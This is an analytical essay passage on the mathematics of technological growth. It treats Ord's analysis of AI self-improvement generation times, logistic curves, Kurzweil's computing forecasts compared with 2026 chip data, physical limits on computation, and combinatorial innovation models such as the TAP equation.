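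| Shortest possible round | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 4 | 32 |
| 1 year | 8 | 512 |
| 3 months | 32 | 537 million |
| 1 month | 64 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 1 week | 256 | over 10^96 |
| none | infinite | no value |

Growth is finite in every row except the last, but the amounts differ greatly. With a minimum generation time of one year, the acceleration adds only four doublings to the five that would have happened by year 10 anyway. With a minimum of one week, speed would rise by a factor greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so something other than the generation time would have to stop the growth. Ord's theorem rules out a literal asymptote in both cases, but the generation time usefully limits forecasts only if its minimum is fairly long.

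### Halving by date and halving by step

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade does not lead to an asymptote. It means that the intervals between innovations halve every decade, but it is easy to confuse with the claim that they halve with every innovation, which does lead to one. Suppose the intervals are ten years long at first. Halving them with every innovation would produce infinitely many innovations within 20 years, whereas halving them every decade produces only four by year 20 and about 1,500 by year 100.

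In this example, the interval after the nth innovation is 10/(1 + 0.69n) years. The intervals shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, like the generation times in Ord's first extreme case, so they also add up to infinity.

Doubling times can cause a similar confusion. Ord relates the doubling time D_n to the generation time T_n by

D_n = T_n / log2(A_n/A_(n−1))

A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling times are therefore useful for comparing speeds, but they do not show how many rounds have taken place. In the earlier example, where a technology gains A² at the end of each year, the doubling times for the first five years are 12, 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. They fall towards zero, nearly halving each year, but there is no asymptote because every round still takes a year. The later years contain more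 doublings, with almost eleven in the fifth. A falling doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential, but whether infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period depends only on the generation time.

### From human speed to machine speed

If AI takes over more and more of its own development, Ord thinks the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
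2. AI does a growing share of the work. Generation times fall, so the growth rate rises and progress is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off in an S-curve.

The example with the three-month minimum goes through the first three phases. Computing speed doubles every two years before AI takes over, then its growth accelerates for less than four years, after which it doubles every three months. The return to exponential growth in phase 3 depends on Ord's assumption that each round improves AI by the same percentage. If each round added the same absolute amount instead, growth would become linear. If the percentage gains kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential even if every round took the same amount of time.

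Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes the transition in phase 2 as a curve joining two straight lines of different slope on a logarithmic axis. The article also offers another explanation for growth of this shape. In financial markets, faster-than-exponential growth usually comes from investors copying one another, and it ends in a crash. The article predicted that investors would invest heavily in AI once it became effective enough, which could produce the same upward bend without any self-improvement.

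Finite growth can still be dangerously fast. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also forecast a finite acceleration. They give a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Ord is more doubtful that an explosion will begin at all. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably would not start one, though he did not rule it out.

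Data from a short period cannot show which of these futures will happen, because the Zeno condition, like the integral test, depends on what has not happened yet. The example with the three-month minimum is identical to the one that reaches infinity at year 4 until year 3.75, so even perfect measurements of every round up to that point could not distinguish them.

Rising growth rates are equally ambiguous. In an example of Ord's, a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in the first year but has no vertical asymptote. A hyperbola could also have growth rates of 10% in month 1 and 30% in month 3, but its rate in month 2 would be 15% instead of 20%, and it would reach infinity in month 4. Measurements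 of AI are too rough to base a forecast on a difference of five percentage points in a single month.

Ord therefore recommends tracking generation times directly, along with how quickly and how far they can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times, especially for a model's initial training on large amounts of data and its later training on tasks with checkable answers.

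## How successive S-curves can add up to an exponential

Even if rounds of improvement are fast, a technology can run out of improvements to make. The usual objection to forecasts of continuing exponential growth is that every real exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, so overall growth stays exponential.

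### The logistic curve and its hidden ceiling

In the standard S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate when A is far below it. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of g, and from then on the amount added each year also shrinks.

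The equation is easiest to solve for 1/A. The gap between 1/A and 1/K shrinks exponentially at the rate g, which gives

A(t) = K / [1 + (K/A0 − 1)e^(−gt)]

The table compares an exponential with three logistic curves. All start at 1 and have g = 0.35 a year.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.75 | 5.73 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
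| 10 | 33.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 |
| 15 | 191 | 160 | 187 | 191 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 523 | 988 | 1,095 |
| 30 | 36,316 | 973 | 7,841 | 35,043 |

At year 10, the curve with the lowest ceiling is 3% below the exponential. An exponential with a growth rate of 0.347 would pass through the same point, so a forecaster would probably conclude that growth was slightly slower than expected. By year 20, the curve is at less than half the exponential's level.

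A logistic curve falls below its early exponential trend by a percentage roughly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. If measurements are accurate to about 10%, nobody can detect the ceiling until the technology has reached about a tenth of it, when only tenfold growth remains. An exponential with a continuous growth rate of 0.35 a year grows tenfold in 6.6 years, so a ceiling ten times as high would delay the slowdown by only that long.

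### What a chain of technologies needs

Kurzweil called each technology in the series a "paradigm", and in 2001 he counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He inferred that computing would keep growing exponentially after integrated circuits reached their limits.

If each technology in such a chain multiplies performance by the same factor M and lasts the same number of years T before the next takes over, performance follows an exponential with waves in it. The average growth rate is (ln M)/T. The table shows what happens when either M or T changes from one technology to the next while the other stays fixed. Each chain starts with a technology that improves performance a thousandfold in 20 years.

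| Later technologies | Improvement after 100 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Same multiple, same interval | 10^15 | exponential |
| Same multiple, each interval 25% longer than the last | 10^9, with a fourth technology under way | slower than exponential |
| Each multiple half the last, same interval | 10^12 | stops at about 3 × 10^16 |
| Same multiple, each interval 25% shorter than the last | no value | vertical asymptote in year 80 |

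Replacing one technology with another therefore does not guarantee exponential growth. Kurzweil argued that replacements would continue because each technology provides better tools for making the next, and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. These factors make a successor more likely, but they do not ensure that it will arrive on time or offer as large an improvement as the last one.

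In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the chain stays on the exponential only if the successor reaches 1,000 by about year 20, when the old technology is still at half its ceiling. Engineers therefore have to develop the successor while the old technology still seems to be doing well. If the successor is ten years late, performance rises only from 500 to 971 during the delay, which is less than one doubling, while the exponential would have doubled five times. If every successor is equally late, growth is still exponential on average, but the average rate falls from 0.35 to 0.23.

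### Modis on slow periods and ceilings

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that such delays are normal. He grants that a new S-curve may continue the growth of an old one, but says slow periods lie between them. He expects no runaway growth before the middle of the century.

Slow periods lower the average growth rate, but growth stays exponential if they are all about the same length. Kurzweil also expects slow periods, and he pointed out a "cascade" of smaller S-curves in two of his charts, with growth levelling off before each new technology. The dispute is therefore about how long the slow periods last, which Modis does not estimate.

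In his main argument, he accepts Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", where growth begins to look explosive, but claims that it can only lie between 10% and 13% of the ceiling. Below 10%, he thinks, a growing thing is too small to seriously affect society, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. At 13%, the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, a gap he considers hard to overlook. Any trend that seems to be approaching its knee would then have only a factor of 7 to 10 left to grow.

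The 15% is correct for a logistic curve, but whether anyone would notice it depends on how irregular the data are. The price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, typically strays from its trend by about 38% in a year. The gap between the exponential and the S-curve reaches that size only at about 30% of the ceiling, when little more than threefold growth remains. Modis is therefore too optimistic about how early a slowdown becomes visible.

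Modis's lower limit is harder to defend. A technology's effect on people depends on what it can do, and if its ceiling is high enough, it may transform society at a thousandth of that ceiling. In the first table, where the ceiling is a million, performance has risen a thousandfold by year 20 but is still only 0.1% of the ceiling. Modis mentions that a seedling is already enormous to a cell in its roots. He dismisses this point of view as distorted, but people who use a technology arguably share it.

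Computing has also outgrown Modis's limit since he wrote. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016. If AI chips began a new S-curve, as Modis could reply, then his factor of 7 to 10 applies only within one technology and doesn't limit growth across successive S-curves.

### Moore's law in 2026

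Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so computing speed rose more quickly than the number of transistors. That extra gain largely ended in the 2000s, when heat stopped chipmakers from raising clock speeds much above three billion cycles a second.

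Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, with transistor features only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would follow, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. Chipmakers are still shrinking silicon transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, although the name no longer refers to a measured length. Neighbouring transistors are still tens of nanometres apart, or more than a hundred atoms. Manufacturers now stack memory chips and parts of transistors, so Kurzweil was partly right about three-dimensional circuits, but the chips are still silicon integrated circuits.

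Transistor counts are growing more slowly, and at greater expense, than they used to. The P100 had about 15 billion transistors, and the processor in the GB300 has 208 billion, spread over two pieces of silicon that work as one. That is a 14-fold increase in nine years, or one doubling every 2.4 years. Epoch estimates that over the same period performance rose about 200-fold and the price rose 5.5-fold. Transistors per dollar therefore rose only about 2.5-fold, although Nvidia's high profit margins and the cost of memory account for some of the price.

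The other gains came mainly from designing chips for AI. Robi Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes improvement beyond the basic trend to specialised circuits and simpler number formats. An AI chip can do more calculations per second if each number has fewer digits, and designers have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and even 4. This is a small S-curve with a known limit, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

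Computing grew faster than exponentially because its second growth curve brought a larger gain than the first in less time, instead of keeping to a regular interval. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper, identifies three growth curves in computing and dates the first to 1890–1960 and the second to 1955–1985. At the doubling times it reports, performance per price rose about a thousandfold in the first curve's 70 years and more than eight-thousandfold in the second's 30.

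Since then the interval between paradigm shifts has lengthened. Kurzweil's series begins with the US census of 1890, and he dates integrated circuits to about 1958, so his first four paradigms fit into 68 years. The fifth has now lasted another 68. He could divide the era of integrated circuits into shorter stages, but then the number of paradigms would depend on how he divided it. If he keeps his five, the history of computing contradicts his claim that the time between shifts halves every decade.

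### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 and 2026

The forecast from Kurzweil's formula for computing, the double exponential fitted to twentieth-century machines, can now be checked. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023 and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, so he also dated a $1,000 computer with that capacity to 2023.

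His own later data are well below this. The price-performance chart in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, ends in 2023 with a Google machine that performs about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. For 2026, the best comparison is Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch lists at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. By convention, one operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations.

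| | Per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Formula for 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Last point on Kurzweil's 2024 chart | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Formula for 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| TPU v6e, bit-operations | 3.6 × 10^15 |
| TPU v6e, 8-bit operations | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| TPU v6e, 16-bit operations | 2.3 × 10^14 |

The formula's prediction is about 80 times too high for 2023, and inflation between the two charts explains less than a factor of two of that gap. For 2026, the prediction is 30 times too high if every bit-operation counts as a calculation, and almost 500 times too high if only 16-bit operations count. The formula predicted that the TPU's level of performance would arrive sometime between 2017 and 2021.

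Other series differ in what they count. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the theoretical peak speed for 32-bit numbers and the purchase price of the graphics chip alone. Another Epoch AI series, for leading data-centre chips, includes the cost of the surrounding server. Kurzweil's chart shows only the machines with the best price-performance of their day, as a speaker explains in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024). Most buyers get less performance per dollar than that. Epoch notes that the average AI chip sold offers less per dollar than the TPU because most of the money goes to Nvidia.

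Kurzweil could defend his 2023 forecast by pointing to the unit he used. In 2001 he wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Dividing the forecast by 100 gives about 10^14, very close to the last point on his 2024 chart.

This brings the level of performance per dollar into line with Kurzweil's forecast, but not the acceleration. Kurzweil fitted the formula to conventional calculations, and it contains no hundredfold jump in 2000. If the unit changes in that year, part of the growth afterward comes from the change. From the formula's value for 2000 to the last point on the 2024 chart, performance per dollar doubled about every 17 months. The formula has a doubling time of 14 months in 2000, falling to 11 months in 2023. Progress was therefore slower than even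 the forecast's initial rate, although the recent figures are boosted by counting calculations that use less precise numbers.

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, an online defence of Kurzweil's curve, adds a 2023 graphics card to the original plot and concludes that the trend has continued almost unchanged. It may well look that way on the plot, but the vertical axis has to cover about 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold error takes up less than a tenth of the axis.

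Kurzweil also made a more cautious forecast. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that in the main text of his 2005 book, he predicted $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, several years later than the formula in the appendix gives. The improvement from the P100 to the GB300 amounts to a doubling every 21 months. If the TPU's performance per dollar grew at that pace from 2026, it would reach 10^17 around 2034 in bit-operations and around 2040 in 8-bit operations. Depending on the unit, the cautious forecast could turn out nearly right.

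### Statistical tests of the curve's shape

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six measures of information technology: the amount of data a device can store, the speed at which a cable can carry data, the speed of calculation, and each of these per unit of cost. Data for five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The team used only record-breaking machines so that they could ignore missing data on lesser ones.

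An earlier analysis of the same data fitted straight lines on a logarithmic axis and treated each machine's deviation from the line as independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues allowed deviations to persist for some years and used a formula equivalent to the power law dA/dt = kA^r, which lets the line curve. In all six series, the fitted curve was a hyperbola, with r above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so they rejected the plain exponential.

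They then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of exponentials that had different growth rates and were joined at a date chosen by the fitting procedure. The score they used is higher for a closer fit and lower for each adjustable number in the formula. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four of the six series, and the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five. These differences were too small for a firm ranking, and the estimated dates of the asymptotes were too uncertain to be useful.

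Nagy and colleagues warned that choosing between curves by goodness of fit alone is dangerous. They also doubted that joined exponentials would forecast well, since a trend that has changed once can change again. That is a fair objection to using joined exponentials for prediction, but they are still a plausible description of the past. If electronics replaced mechanical calculators and then improved at a faster but constant rate, one would expect two growth rates with a break between them. The tests establish that growth accelerated over more than a century, but not whether it accelerated continuously.

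Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argued in *The singularity as a phase transition* that forecasters should treat a good hyperbolic fit as a warning that some other kind of growth will take over before the asymptote.

Later data suggest that such a change has already happened in the price of computing. The AI chips discussed above doubled their performance per dollar every 21 months. For 2025, Kurzweil's double exponential implies a doubling time of 11 months, and the matching hyperbola implies 3.5 months. Epoch AI's older *Trends in GPU price performance* found even longer doubling times of 2.3 years for graphics chips measured with 16-bit numbers and almost three years for the top chips. None of these figures shows the acceleration that either curve requires.

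### How forecast errors grow

A trend can also be irregular without changing its shape. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much this matters by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting costs that were already on record. They used 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Their model is a random walk on a logarithmic scale:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

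Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. A shock shifts all later costs, because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of years. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about nine times that of a one-year forecast.

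The errors in more than 6,000 forecasts grew with τ as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond added this to the model, it matched the errors for forecasts of up to 20 years. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though they had less data for these.

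Their figures for transistors show that long forecasts are very uncertain. The price per transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data, so the central forecast for the next 20 years is a 22,000-fold fall, with a 95% range from about 600-fold to about 800,000-fold. For a 23-year forecast, the range extends a factor of about 50 above and below the central forecast, or more than 500 if prices fluctuate as much as DRAM prices. Kurzweil's 80-fold error for 2023 is large by this standard but not extraordinary.

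These ranges assume that the average rate of improvement stays the same. Farmer and Lafond also studied only technologies that had clearly improved, dropping 13 of the original 66 because the evidence of improvement was too weak. Their results describe the risk of extrapolating an established trend, but are of little help in predicting whether a new technology will develop one.

Another approach is to forecast from total production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with forecasts based on time alone and found that in the vast majority of cases the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so production data did little to prevent the large errors.

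### Physical limits on computation

Physics limits the whole chain of computing technologies, and the nearest limit concerns energy. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is Landauer's principle. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

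Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second per watt. Each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation erases many bits. If it erases 16, the chip uses about 16 million times the minimum, and if it erases a thousand, about 250,000 times. Rahman finds that efficiency has doubled every two years. At that pace, chips would reach the minimum between about 2058 and 2070.

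Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle perform any calculation with reversible steps, which preserve enough information to run backwards. Engineers have built reversible circuits that release less heat. A real computer would still have to erase some bits to correct its errors, so it could reduce the heat but not eliminate it.

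Lloyd's limit on speed applies to reversible computers too. Quantum mechanics requires a system with average energy E to take at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, however its designers divide the work among its parts. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations per second.

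When computers would reach these limits depends on the growth curve. Suppose that $1,000 buys a kilogram of computer. Doubling every 21 months from the TPU's 3.6 × 10^15 bit-operations per second, computers would reach the limit for ordinary matter around 2170 and the absolute limit around 2230. Kurzweil's formula puts those dates at about 2075 and 2090. He wrote in 2001 that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century, but his formula gives about 2 × 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. Even at the absolute limit, a computer that fast would weigh about 42,000 tonnes.

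## What happens when technologies are combined

Kurzweil's formula covers only computing, but his forecast also requires advances in one field to speed up the others. Writers on technology policy call this convergence. The term spread through *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report on a 2001 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. The report, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, applied the term to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), a list close to GNR. It recommended making these fields a national research priority to improve human abilities.

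In *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, Bainbridge and Roco (2005) argued that scientific fields were merging, and size was central to their case. They pointed out that the building blocks of living cells and the smallest parts of computer chips both measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, so researchers can often use tools from one field in the other. They wrote that the merging was happening "apparently at an accelerating rate", but did not estimate the rate.

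### Tools that pass from one field to another

Genome sequencing depends on computing. The machines that sequenced the first human genome could read only several hundred DNA letters at a time, so computers had to find where the fragments overlapped and join them. The company Celera had about 27 million fragments, which makes 370 trillion possible pairs. Later machines used digital cameras to photograph millions of fragments at once as glowing chemical labels marked each letter. Computing and image sensors sped up reading and assembling DNA, but helped much less with finding out what a gene does.

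DNA arrays are made with a method from chip-making. Chipmakers shine light through a patterned mask to mark out circuits on silicon. In the early 1990s, Stephen Fodor and colleagues used masks to choose the spots on a glass surface where the next DNA letter would attach. Because DNA has four letters, strands 25 letters long need at most 100 exposures, whether the array holds a thousand different strands or a million. With these arrays, biologists could measure the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment.

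Protein design draws on both computing and sequencing. AlphaFold 2, the AI system Google DeepMind used to predict protein shapes in 2020, learned from about 170,000 known structures and from large databases of protein sequences, most of which came from sequenced genomes. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle turned a similar network into RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins. For several targets, the team found binding proteins by testing fewer than a hundred designs, where earlier methods had needed tens of thousands. The team still had to make each of these proteins and test it in the laboratory.

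In all three cases, computing contributed more to biology than biology did to computing. Better knowledge of genes has done little to make processors faster. The shape of the curve depends on which field helps the other, and on whether that help adds to the field's growth or multiplies it. In the table, computing and biology both start at a level of 1 and initially grow by 7% a year.

| How the fields affect each other | Biology after 50 years | Vertical asymptote |
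|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3% of its own level to the other's yearly growth, and the other 4% is internal | 33 | none |
| Biology's percentage rate is proportional to the level of computing, which gets no help | 9 × 10^13 | none |
| Each field's percentage rate is proportional to the other's level | no value | year 14.3 |

In the first row, convergence raises biology well above the 7.4 it would otherwise reach, but growth is still exponential. In the second row, biology follows a double exponential. The third row has an asymptote because each field multiplies the other's growth. There would still be an asymptote if each field's percentage growth rate rose only with the tenth root of the other's level, though not until year 143. Evidence that computing has sped up biology therefore does not establish the strongest form of Kurzweil's argument, which also needs biology to strongly speed up computing.

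### Counting pairs

Another way to model convergence is to count combinations. Each of n components can join n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten components make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share s of the pairs yields a new component each year, then

dn/dt = s·n(n − 1)/2

For large n, this is almost the power law with r = 2, so growth is hyperbolic. With 100 components and a share of one in a thousand, about five new components appear in the first year, and the total number of components becomes infinite after 20 years.

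In this equation, however, every pair gets a chance each year, no matter how often it has failed. If each pair instead gets only one chance, the first 4,950 pairs yield about five new components, the 510 pairs that these make possible yield half a component on average, and growth stops at about 106 components. Growth continues indefinitely only if more than about one pair in 200 succeeds. Reality is probably somewhere in between, because a failed combination can succeed once its parts improve. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the aeroplane, which combined a glider with an internal combustion engine and became possible only once engines were light enough.

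In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014) compared the pair model with US patents from 1835 to 2010. They estimated r at about 1 during the Industrial Revolution, 0.5 for a long period afterwards, and 2 from 1980, although one graph caption gives 1.5 for the last period. A hyperbola fitted to the recent data reached infinity in 2027. They cautioned that it was hard to decide which years to include, and that changes at the patent office had affected the numbers.

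US patents have not followed that hyperbola, which implies that their total would grow more than fourfold between the end of 2010 and June 2024. Patent numbers rose by only about half in that time, reaching 12 million. The eleventh and twelfth million patents each took the US Patent and Trademark Office about three years to issue, which is close to linear growth.

Solé and colleagues also showed that growth could be linear if inventions lose their usefulness exponentially as they age, because only a limited number of recent inventions can then be combined. If engineers draw on the newest 10,000 inventions, for example, there are always about 50 million usable pairs, and a fixed share of them yields the same number of new inventions every year. An asymptote remains possible if usefulness falls more slowly, as age raised to the power −γ. It occurs whenever the number of inventions needed to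 make a new one exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so for pairs, γ must be below 0.5.

### The TAP equation

The biologist Stuart Kauffman also counts combinations of three or more things. His theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) holds that what people can make next depends on what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, give the theory this form:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ α_i·C(M(t), i), for i from 2 to M(t)

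Here M(t) is the number of different objects at step t, and μ is the share that goes out of use at each step. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from those available, and α_i is the share of these combinations that produces something new.

If every combination works and nothing goes out of use, the number of objects, M, becomes 2^M − 1 at each step. Two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. If only one combination in a hundred works, M grows slowly for a long time and then just as explosively. Starting from 2, it takes about 52 steps to reach 3 and another 16 to reach 4, but it passes ten billion by step 85.

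When every α_i equals α, the wait for the next object is about 1/[α(2^M − M − 1)] steps. Each new object at least doubles the number of combinations, so each wait is at most half as long as the one before, and the waits add up to at most twice the first. M would therefore become infinite at a finite date if it could grow continuously. In the equation, M stays finite only because every step takes a fixed time, as in Ord's theorem. For a continuous version, *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives the time left before the asymptote as proportional to 2^−M, so starting with one more object halves that time.

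Obsolescence prevents the explosion only above a certain rate. In the example with one success in a hundred, M shrinks to nothing if more than 0.5% of objects go out of use at each step. Below that rate M still explodes, and a rate of 0.4% only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 167. This result seems to differ from that of Solé and colleagues because inventions in their model become obsolete as newer ones accumulate, which limits the number in use. In the TAP equation, the share of objects lost is fixed while the number of combinations grows without limit.

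Cortês and colleagues also studied a version in which people often improve single objects and only rarely combine them. Growth is almost exactly exponential until there are enough combinations to dominate it, around step 210 in their example. The exponential phase shows almost no sign of the coming explosion, so a long record of steady growth cannot rule one out.

Koppl and colleagues use TAP to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their view, people have tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, so a sudden take-off was bound to come eventually and needed no special cause in eighteenth-century England. *Biocosmology* (2022) describes human technology as a long, slow build-up that led to explosive growth in recent decades. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) extends the pattern to molecules since the beginning of the universe and to living species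 over four billion years. Cortês and colleagues suggest that TAP might also describe humanity's growing damage to the environment.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Koppl and colleagues matched their model to world economic output from AD 1 to 2015, but they allowed combinations of at most four goods. They also took population growth from historical estimates instead of deriving it, so part of the upward bend in output came from the population data. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), a mathematical study of a random version of TAP, acknowledges that population growth is a simple explanation for the shape of the output curve. A plain exponential looks much the same on linear axes, so the shape alone is weak evidence that combinations caused the growth.

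### Who tests the combinations?

The TAP equation requires someone to try the combinations. The 127 objects in the fourth place of the sequence can form about 1.7 × 10^38 combinations. If eight billion people each tested one per second, they would need about 7 × 10^20 years to test them all, or roughly 50 billion times the age of the universe. Cortês and colleagues mention that the number of inventors might limit the testing of inventions, but leave this for future work.

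The economist Martin Weitzman had built a growth model around this limit more than twenty years earlier. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. The number of possible crosses eventually outgrows any exponential, but turning a promising cross into something usable takes money and labour, which do not grow that fast. In the model, the long-run limit on growth is therefore the capacity to process ideas rather than the supply of possible ideas.

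In the earlier example with 100 components, suppose that researchers can test at most 10,000 pairs a year. After six years there are 142 components, enough to form 10,000 pairs, and from then on research yields ten new components a year. There are about 280 components in year 20, when the original equation reaches infinity. The number of possible pairs affects growth early on, but in the long run the number of components grows at the same rate as testing capacity, for example 3% a year.

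Even if every combination could be tested, technology might not improve explosively. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones treats each combination as a recipe of random quality. The economy benefits from the quality of the best recipe, not the number of recipes. If recipes become exponentially rarer as quality rises, the best of K recipes improves only with the logarithm of K. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and 20 make about a million, but the best of the million is only about twice as good as the best of the thousand. The quality of the best recipe is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients, and grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does.

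This result depends on how rare exceptional recipes are. If their frequency falls off as a power of quality instead of exponentially, the best recipe improves as a power of K, and quality would grow explosively if the number of combinations did. The TAP equation does not account for differences in quality, so it gives a new kind of spoon the same weight as a new kind of engine.

### Automated research

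AI could weaken Weitzman's limit in two ways. It could choose better combinations to test, or it could make each test cheaper.

Some evidence supports the first. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that patent language contains signs of a new combination years before anyone makes it, with statistical traces up to two decades ahead. The signs are visible only across the whole body of patents, so no inventor could spot them by reading a few. But predictions of what people will patent are easier to check than predictions of what will prove valuable, and the method might miss combinations that nobody is moving towards yet.

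Choosing better combinations to test also speeds up progress more than it changes the pattern of growth. If AI made each test in the example ten times as likely to succeed, researchers who can run at most 10,000 tests a year would produce 100 new components a year instead of ten, but growth would still be linear once they reached that limit.

The second effect depends on the kind of test. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write many versions of a program and a computer to score them, so cheaper computing directly meant more tests. One of its scheduling methods recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Robin, a biology system that the research organisation FutureHouse presented in the same month, proposed an existing eye drug as a treatment for a form of macular degeneration, planned the experiments and analysed the data. People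 carried out the laboratory work, and only clinical trials can show whether the drug helps patients.

In software and parts of mathematics, AI can automate nearly the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas. In medicine and materials, it has mainly helped propose ideas faster, and Weitzman already considered ideas abundant. The slowest remaining step limits the gain. Robots could take over more of the laboratory work, but innovation would approach a vertical asymptote only if testing capacity grew more than proportionally with the number of technologies, and none of these systems has been shown to produce such growth.

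### Attempts to measure convergence

Researchers have tried to find out whether the NBIC fields are merging. In a chapter of Bainbridge and Roco's book, Evan Michelson proposed five indicators: government spending, university programmes, alliances between companies, companies' moves into new fields, and patents. All five were rising. For example, the US government requested $849 million for nanotechnology in 2004, about 10% more than Congress had provided the year before, and 19 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index were funding research in the field.

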